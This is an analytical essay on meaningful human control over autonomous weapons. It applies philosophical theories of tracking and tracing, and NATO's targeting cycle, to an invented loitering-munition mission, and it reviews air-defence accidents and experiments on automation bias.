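# Commander's Intent, Rules of Engagement and Humanitarian Law as Levels of Reasons for Autonomous Weapons

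## Autonomous weapons, human control and the reasons behind an act

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. Another is a shipboard defence system that fires by itself at incoming missiles. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Much of the dispute over them is about what soldiers, commanders, engineers and governments must still decide, know and answer for when a machine takes the last step before an attack.

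People who use force in war act on reasons at several levels. An operator intends to strike a particular vehicle, and the commander's plan gives the strike a purpose. Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and how force may be used. They restrict both the strike and the plan, and international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, restricts them in turn. The whole operation serves political aims. According to one philosophical theory, human control over an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon's behaviour responds to reasons like these.

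### In, on and out of the loop

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 gave a much-quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision dropped the word "human", but as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it also defined an operator as a person, so little changed. The category includes weapons that an operator supervises, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

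Writers often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

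Supervised weapons are common. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that at least 30 countries had them. These weapons defend ships, vehicles and bases against rockets, missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. People control them by setting their rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on and switching them off when the situation no longer suits them. Unsupervised weapons are rarer but not new. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can choose and attack targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

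The boundaries between these positions are not sharp. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The same hardware can fit either description, depending on how an armed force chooses to operate it. The Pentagon also lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft have spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear whether that person also selected each lone tank the drones might now find.

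US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has no formal definition. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, the policy does not require a human in the loop. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive that sets this policy.

### Meaningful human control

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone as "only a small technical step", and stated that this would be lawful if the controlling system assessed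 the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control excludes very little, because humans would set some parameters for any weapon that anyone envisages, and it argued that setting parameters is not enough.

The group wanted human control over each individual attack and named some minimum requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and why a given object has become a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the result. In the group's view, one attack may include several target objects, but humans lose control once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require someone to reconsider the target and context.

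The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, certain functions of weapons or attacks. Article 36 itself asked diplomats when control stops being meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept from 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase and privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. She insists that it referred to processes and rules for the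 use of force and never to physical control, which no one has even over an arrow in flight.

States are still discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It is still undecided whether the instrument will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

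There was early agreement that control has to amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", in the words of Article 36 (2015). Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without any idea of the target or the consequences. They compare this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. But the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The amount of machinery between person and target is much the same in both cases, so it cannot be the difference between them.

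Horowitz and Scharre therefore ask for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, makes the stricter demand that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reject this demand because people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. The objection is fair, but a requirement for "enough information" gives engineers little guidance on what to build.

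### From free will to weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that a person can be in the loop yet have no influence on the most morally important parts of the process. Even someone whose deliberate act contributes to an attack may lack control if they cannot react properly under the circumstances or misjudge what the system can do.

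They look for a better standard in the free will debate, specifically in compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary and perhaps deterministic causes. Compatibilists do not base responsibility on a special uncaused human power, so they need not conclude that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over part of a decision.

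They borrow the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that responsibility for an action requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control when the process that leads to the action is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A process is responsive if, across a broad enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and would act on them. This condition is not met when someone with agoraphobia sees a stranger outside who needs help and knows that helping is right, but still cannot leave the house. A process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Brainwashing rules out this kind of ownership, but tossing a coin to settle an important matter does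 not, because the person knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision process to everything through which people act, including operators, interfaces, software and the weapon itself. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

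### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which does not count beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. Rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Federer does go on to win. The viewer's belief is true and had good grounds, but the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost. Nozick held that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

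Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a soldier who uses some system to find out whether children are present at a target. Let P stand for "children are present" and R for "the system reports children". Let the arrow □→ mean "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". When the soldier uses the system, two conditions must hold:

- ¬P □→ ¬R: if no children were present, the system would not report any.
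- P □→ R: if children were present, the system would report them.

The arrow matters because a plain "if ... then" is too easily satisfied. In standard logic, "if children are present, the system reports them" is true at every target where there are no children, even for a detector that never reports anything. Such a detector would make no errors over a hundred targets without children. It fails the counterfactual version, which requires that it would have reported children had they been there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point with an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Changing the background would have exposed this fault, but adding more photographs of the same sort would not.

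Tracking requires a system to detect the relevant facts and to vary its behaviour with the moral reasons of the people who sent it. A system that detects children and strikes anyway meets only the first requirement. In the paper's continuation of the case, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be legitimate targets. That may justify a change of plan, and if it does, the system's behaviour must change too. Either requirement can fail separately. A weapon may have good sensors but no instruction that connects "children" with "do not fire", or it may have the instruction but sensors that cannot tell a child from an adult.

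The condition applies to the whole system of people and machines. An operator who has a live picture and can abort the attack can supply responsiveness that the munition lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that designers can also choose a machine's surroundings to keep it away from situations it handles badly. In 2018 they judged that weapons that start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, because the robots of the time could not tell civilians who had apparently joined the fighting from other civilians. They left open the possibility that later weapons could be under such control in suitable operations.

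No real detector meets the two conditions in every conceivable situation. The paper accepts probabilistic systems and calls for a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand, but it does not set one. Someone else has to decide how often a weapon may fail to detect a child, and across what range of weather, clothing and terrain it must meet that standard.

### Tracing

Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. A driver too drunk to react, for example, is responsible for a crash because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to chains of several people. An airline pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for the system that steers the aircraft away from collisions. If the pilot has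 made the proper checks and the system still fails, responsibility may trace to someone earlier in the chain. Designers in turn owe users a system that the users can check.

The person responsible for a weapon's use must also understand the weapon. Suppose its programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that role but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. This leaves a gap in responsibility, even though nobody has bad intentions and every task is assigned to someone.

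This makes tracing harder to satisfy than it looks on an organisation chart. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed factors a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone, including its accuracy and explosive power, the civilians nearby, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chances of switching it off at once, its software's resistance to tampering and its operators' training. Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing and attacking targets keep sufficient control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that commanders will consider all these factors merely because a procedure requires it.

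### The proximity scale

Tracking refers to "relevant" reasons but does not order them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders them on a "proximity scale", which runs from proximal reasons, close to an act, to distal reasons, further from it.

The idea of levels of reasons draws on the philosophy of action, where a single movement can have several correct explanations nested inside each other. Michael Bratman distinguished intentions for the present moment from intentions for later, which typically belong to plans. Plans control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent and push a person's other intentions towards consistency. Joseph Raz held that rules and norms are similar reasons, because they too coordinate and structure the intentions closer to the act. Including them extends the scale from an individual's plans to a society's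 laws. Different agents typically hold the reasons at different levels, from the user of a machine to the government.

Time and complexity determine how proximal or distal a reason is. Only relative time matters. A Mars rover turns about 14 minutes after a steering command is sent from Earth, but the command is still the most proximal human reason for the turn. Similarly, an operator's decision to launch can be the most proximal human reason for an attack that happens hours later. Complexity matters because distal reasons are made up of simpler ones, and they explain and affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. An intention to get home, for example, affects a car only once something turns it into steering and braking. The person who holds the distal reason need not do this conversion, and with an autonomous weapon the machine does much of it.

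A fatal crash in 2016 shows why the order is useful. A Tesla with its Autopilot engaged drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car was under control with respect to the driver's proximal intentions, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal and it took over the driving when he let go. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not serve that intention by, for example, slowing to a stop when he no longer reacted to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control. Better automation can increase such control if it also makes the system respond to distal reasons.

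They also sketch a rule for conflicts, under which a system responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Designers could instead give the user's wishes more weight, so a reason's distance from the act does not by itself determine its authority. They consider the objection that no machine understands reasons well enough to apply such a rule, and answer that the system includes people and that designers can build the right responses into it in advance. For a weapon, this leaves people with the difficulty of translating a plan or a law into settings.

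The theory also does not settle whose reasons count. The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human, so a weapon might be under meaningful human control while following the reasons of a legislator or designer rather than those of its operator. Choosing whose reasons should count is a normative decision, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant that people who accept the theory can still disagree about whether a given weapon meets its requirements.

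They also grant that a system under control may pursue bad goals. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. In their view, both conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is clearly culpable. But this conclusion depends on treating the commander's reasons as the relevant ones. If the relevant reasons are those of the states that made the law, the weapon fails to track them in this attack.

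## The levels of reasons in a military operation

Armed forces' written procedures set out whose reasons count in an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and its American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describe nearly the same six-phase targeting cycle, which runs from political objectives to an assessment of the attack. In each phase, people at a known rank make decisions and record them, so one can trace a reason from a government down to the person or machine that attacks.

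### The bridge mission

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that may strike armoured vehicles in a 6 by 4 km area for 40 minutes. After launch, it finds, selects and attacks vehicles by itself. The commander wants to keep a river bridge in the area intact for later use. The rules of engagement forbid strikes within 300 m of a hospital, which is also in the area. The government forbids strikes across a border that runs 1 km beyond the area's eastern edge.

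The mission is invented, but engineers have built weapons like this. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, calls them "bounded search weapons" in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). One, the American LOCAAS, was a munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles (about 160 km²), nearly seven times the area of the bridge mission's box. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer flight.

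### The six phases

Phase 1 begins with governments. In NATO they meet in the North Atlantic Council, which sets the operation's objectives and desired end state, approves the rules of engagement and the broad classes of target, and authorises a level of collateral damage. NATO's supreme commander in Europe turns these decisions into military direction. The commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation, then adds an intent, objectives and guidance. In the American version, the president and the defence secretary shape this phase. The main document is a targeting annex to the operation plan, which lists the criteria for identifying targets and the posts that may approve attacks. In the bridge mission, the border ban, the 300 m rule and the wish to keep the bridge all come from this phase.

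In phase 2, target development, intelligence staff study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and work out which objects and people each system depends on. A board under the task force commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks every candidate against the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and assesses how reliable the sources are. Valid targets go on the joint target list. Some also go on a restricted target list, and forces may attack these only in certain ways or at certain times, or for now not at all. The bridge belongs on the restricted list if the enemy's use of it makes it a lawful target.

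The hospital goes on a third list, the no-strike list, which includes both legally protected objects and objects that NATO spares for policy reasons. A unit that receives only the coordinates cannot tell which reason applies to an entry. The difference matters because the right authority can lift a policy restriction, but legal protection ends only if the facts change, for example if the enemy turns an empty hospital into a command post.

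In phase 3, capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to targets. They advise the commander on whether the force can attack a target lawfully, and they do collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting civilian harm. In this phase they would choose the loitering munition and work out what its warhead might do to the bridge or to houses along the road. The phase produces a list of nominated targets and a draft list of priorities.

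In phase 4, the task force commander approves the list of priorities, which then becomes a formal order to the land, air, maritime and other component commands, each of which receives its share. The commander can still cancel an attack if the staff find no way to reduce the expected collateral damage. A target that exceeds the commander's authority goes to a higher headquarters, and sometimes to the council. In this phase, people mostly decide relative importance, such as whether destroying the tanks is worth more than destroying the artillery behind them.

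In phase 5, mission planning and execution, component commanders issue orders, and units plan the details and attack. For the bridge mission, this is when someone enters the corners of the box, the time limit and the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the munition treats as a target. In phase 6, assessment, staff estimate the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to attack again or take the target off the list. Their findings may lead the commander to revise existing reasons, but the staff don't set new ones.

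The phases need not follow a strict order, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that staff may carry out some steps at the same time. Not every attack goes through the cycle. NATO excludes close combat from it and does not let it limit self-defence. The law still applies to a soldier who returns fire without having had a target list to consult.

### Approval before the target appears

The armoured vehicles in the box are hard to list because nobody knows in advance where each one will be. Armed forces use deliberate targeting for targets they can plan against and dynamic targeting for those that turn up during current operations, usually within the next 24 hours. On-call targets fall between the two. Planners expect to find them and prepare an attack, but set no time for it. A tank company that intelligence staff expect to pass through the box would be an on-call target.

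Dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence within phase 5. In most versions, the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds an "exploit" step after the attack, to take advantage of any opportunity the attack creates.

- **Find:** sensors detect something, and staff decide whether it deserves attention.
- **Fix:** staff identify and locate it, make a first estimate of the risks and work out how long they have to act.
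- **Track:** sensors follow it so that the identification stays valid, and staff watch how civilians nearby move and behave.
- **Target:** staff check the rules of engagement, the limits on collateral damage and the position of friendly forces. They choose a weapon, and someone with the authority gives final approval.
- **Engage:** the unit attacks and monitors the surroundings.
- **Assess:** staff examine the result and decide whether to recommend another attack.

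When people carry out this sequence, they find, identify and follow a particular vehicle before giving final approval to strike it. With the loitering munition, an officer approves the launch for a box and a class of vehicle before any particular vehicle has been found. All the checks of the "target" step must therefore cover whatever might appear in 24 km² over 40 minutes.

### Five levels on one scale

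The table applies the proximity scale to the cycle, starting with the reason closest to the attack.

| Level | Who holds the reason | Where it enters the cycle | In the bridge mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision | The operator and the unit | Phase 5: component orders and the weapon's settings | Strike armoured vehicles in the box for 40 minutes |
| Commander's plan and intent | The task force commander and component commanders | Phases 1 and 4: operation plan, targeting annex, list of priorities | Keep the bridge intact |
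| Rules of engagement | Governments approve them; commanders propose and apply them | Phase 1: rules issued with the operation plan | No strikes within 300 m of the hospital |
| Humanitarian law | The states that made it | Before phase 1; legal advisers and commanders apply it throughout | Attack only military targets and spare protected people and objects |
| Political aims | Governments, jointly and at home | Phase 1: political direction and approved classes of target | No strikes across the border |

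Political aims come last because they explain why there is an operation at all.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that someone who takes a train plans to arrive at a certain time without intending any particular speed or turn. Similarly, the operator of the munition intends to destroy armoured vehicles, but at launch has no intention about any particular one.

### Meeting one level and failing another

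Suppose the munition finds a tank halfway across the bridge and dives on it. The tank is a lawful target, and the strike is inside the box, within the time, and well away from the hospital and the border. The weapon has hit an armoured vehicle, as the operator launched it to do, but the explosion breaks the bridge. The commander can no longer use it, which damages the plan the launch was meant to serve.

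If the tank were instead in an empty field 200 m from the hospital, an attack with a small warhead might endanger no civilians, and humanitarian law might allow it. The rules of engagement would still forbid it. A weapon's failure to follow this rule could stay hidden for a long time. If we treat the hospital as a point, the forbidden circle covers about 0.28 km², or 1.2% of the box. A munition that lacked the 300 m setting and attacked vehicles scattered evenly over the box would still have a 55% chance of making fifty attacks without breaking the rule. Fifty attacks without a violation would therefore be weak evidence that the weapon tracks this reason.

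A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h from the edge of the box reaches the border in 90 seconds. If the munition checks that the vehicle is inside the box only when it selects the target, it may follow the vehicle across the border. The operator and the commander might both be content with the hit, but the government would face the incident it wanted to avoid.

An armoured ambulance is a harder case because it may have the same hull as a troop carrier and so match the target profile. Suppose one is inside the box, away from the bridge, the hospital and the border, and the munition strikes it in the thirtieth minute. Every setting has worked as intended, but the law protects the vehicle. The munition could also dive on a burnt-out wreck in an empty field, which would break none of the restrictions but achieve nothing for the operator.

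### Rank is not distance

The cycle fits the scale well in one respect. The border ban, a distal reason, reaches the munition only through more proximal ones. A government decides on the ban, the task force commander includes it in the plan, a component command puts it into an order, and a unit turns it into coordinates. If any of them leaves it out, the munition will not respond to it, even if the government firmly supports the ban.

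A command chain sorts people by rank, but people of high rank do not always have distal reasons. The supreme commander, the council or a national government must review any planned action against a target that NATO classes as sensitive. A minister who approves an attack on one named building has a reason very close to the act. Reasons also pass from lower levels to higher ones, because component commands nominate targets and so influence the list they later receive as an order.

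An alliance also has more than one chain, because each country can attach conditions to the use of its own forces, and its representative at the task force can veto their part in an attack. If only the country that owns the munition has banned strikes across the border, the ban applies to this munition but not to an ally's aircraft. A single chain from operator to government can therefore describe one attack by one country's weapon, but not the whole operation.

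### A further level or a limit on every level

Humanitarian law fits the scale least well, because a soldier can act on it directly. If a gunner, in place of the munition, were ordered to destroy the armoured vehicle and saw a red cross on its side, the gunner could hold fire because of the law, against the order and without relying on the commander's plan. NATO expects the people who carry out an attack to apply the law themselves, based on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. Lower commanders keep their own responsibility even after a headquarters has validated the target.

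The gunner still formed a proximal intention not to fire, and the law affected the act through that intention, so the scale still describes how one person gets from reasons to an act. But this does not show that reasons pass down the chain one level at a time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a civilian example of a reason that skips levels. They imagine a tired driver who wants to pass the scene of a crash. The car takes over, pulls in and calls the emergency services, because its designers have given the legal duty to help priority over the driver's plan to go home. Similarly, a manufacturer could build a munition that never attacks a vehicle with a recognised red cross, whatever the operator enters.

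Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule for conflicts favours the more distal reason. Applied to the table's current ranking, it would let political aims override humanitarian law. Moving the law to the last row, beyond political aims, would avoid this, but the rows for the operator, the commander and the government form a chain of purposes to which the law doesn't belong. An operator strikes a tank to stop an advance, and a commander stops the advance to hold a province, but nobody strikes a tank in order to comply with humanitarian law.

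It makes more sense to treat the law as a limit on every level. Let *L* be the set of attacks that the law permits, *G* those that the government's restrictions permit, *R* those that the rules of engagement permit and *C* those that the commander's restrictions permit. The munition may carry out only attacks in all four sets:

*L* ∩ *G* ∩ *R* ∩ *C*

The sets can be applied in any order because each restriction can only remove attacks. This matches NATO's principle that targeting guidance may be stricter than the law but never more permissive. The prohibitions can't conflict with one another, since a munition that holds fire satisfies them all. A conflict arises only when someone orders an attack that lies outside one of the sets, and then it matters who can change that set. The commander can give up the bridge and the government can lift its border ban, but nobody in the chain of command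 can set aside the law. For each restricted target, planners must record who may lift the restriction.

This picture simplifies the law in two ways. Besides removing attacks from a list, the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. States also disagree about what belongs in *L*. According to NATO's text, if an enemy puts a command post in a hospital, forces may attack the hospital only once it no longer works as one. The United States formally rejected this passage, arguing that an enemy could then shield a command post by keeping the wards open. It also rejected the presumption that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian in cases of doubt. The same munition could therefore need different settings depending on which state uses it.

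Despite both complications, the law is still a limit rather than another level of purpose, but an autonomous weapon changes how that limit takes effect. The gunner could see the red cross and apply the law on the spot. The law affects the munition's attack only through what people built into the weapon or entered before launch, unless someone is watching and can still call off the attack.

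## What the operator of an autonomous weapon decides

A gunner who fires a guided missile at a tank decides which object to attack, and roughly where and when the missile will hit it, even if a computer steers the missile. The operator of an autonomous weapon decides more generally what kind of object the weapon may attack, in which area and for how long. Richard Moyes, in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what".

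### Choosing a target profile

The operator first chooses a target profile, or a weapon whose manufacturer has set one. Landmines have the simplest profiles. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kg. Other weapons respond to the heat pattern of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile. A profile can contain only what the sensors measure, so the 10 kg mine also kills civilians and animals.

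Suppose an operator wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that attacks anything with the heat pattern of a vehicle engine. If the area holds *m* armoured vehicles and *c* civilian ones, and the weapon is equally likely to come across any of them first, its first strike hits an armoured vehicle with probability *m* / (*m* + *c*). With three armoured vehicles and twelve civilian ones, that is 20%. A narrower heat profile would spare more civilian vehicles, but the weapon would also miss armoured vehicles with slightly unusual heat patterns. Moyes argues that operators need to know everything that fits the profile, including the things they don't want to hit. Testing the weapon only on armoured vehicles would not show which other objects fit.

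Even a profile that fits only armoured vehicles can lead to the wrong strike, as with the armoured ambulance in the bridge mission. The operator wanted to strike vehicles that take part in the fighting, and a troop carrier converted into an ambulance no longer does. Let A stand for "the vehicle is an ambulance" and S for "the weapon strikes it". Tracking requires A □→ ¬S, but for this weapon A □→ S holds. Better hull recognition would not help, because the weapon has recognised the hull correctly. It would also wrongly strike an enemy vehicle that the operator's own side had captured and was driving.

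Engineers could design the weapon to exclude vehicles marked with a red cross, but a heat sensor may not detect paint, and a camera may miss it under mud. Moyes adds that many types of vehicle serve as ambulances. He also objects that the law, as he reads it, requires attackers to presume that an object is civilian unless they have evidence to the contrary, whereas this weapon would attack whatever matched its profile unless the object showed a sign of protection. He fears that commanders would rely on the exclusion and use the weapon where they would otherwise have held back. An exclusion that works can still prevent some wrong strikes, so it is sensible to do as Moyes suggests and build it in where it helps, but estimate civilian harm as if it were absent.

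### Setting limits and activating the weapon

The operator next sets where and for how long the weapon may search. Checking what is in the area at launch is not enough, because traffic that is far outside it can enter before the search ends. In the bridge mission, the munition searches for 40 minutes, long enough for a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h to cover about 27 km.

The chance of an unwanted hit also grows with the number of strikes. Suppose 5% of a weapon's strikes hit something that fits the profile but that the operator did not want to hit, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is then 5% for one strike and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for ten.

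Then the operator activates the weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting in 2016, Roff and Moyes say a person should do this while the information the decision is based on is still relevant. For example, a photograph of an empty road at noon is weak evidence about the same road at three o'clock, when children are walking home from school.

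At this point the operator does not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make. By contrast, the user of a guided missile aimed at one tank has only one strike to assess.

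### Watching and aborting

After activation, the operator can at most watch the weapon and stop it. According to the ICRC, a person supervises almost every autonomous weapon now in use and can intervene. Mines are an obvious exception. The ICRC also says that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

To stop a wrong attack, an operator needs a working link, a picture good enough to reveal the mistake, and enough time. An operator who sees only the munition's own heat image may be no better than the munition at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier. A munition that starts its dive 1 km from the target at 50 m/s hits it after 20 seconds, and the operator has to notice the problem, decide and send the command within that time. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed a proposal that operators be able to deactivate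 such weapons, but cautioned diplomats against seeing this as a solution in itself.

### Air-defence accidents

Air-defence crews have long supervised automated weapons, and they have made mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

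In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

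Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for unjustified distrust of one. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. A general instruction to distrust the machine might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes.

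### Experiments on automation bias

A few accidents cannot show how common either tendency is. Researchers have tried to measure both in experiments, with very different results.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found strong automation bias among 135 participants in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. They could not see the symbol again, and nobody told them how often the robot was right. Participants who reversed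 their answer had initially been less confident than those who kept it.

Military trainees did better on a task where they could check the answer. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. An AI or a human analyst usually then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could then change their own. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

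In the easier rounds, where all the features needed for a correct answer were visible, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

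Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. The figure for cadets is doubtful evidence of widespread algorithm aversion. They say they analyzed only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but 236 cadets, five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions make about 524 trials in total, and the analysis includes 516. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets were already right and had no reason to switch.

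The largest military study used an imitation of a real decision-support system, software that recommends targets to the people who make the formal decision. It consisted of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias, but a preference for officers does not show that participants would have caught a wrong recommendation from either source.

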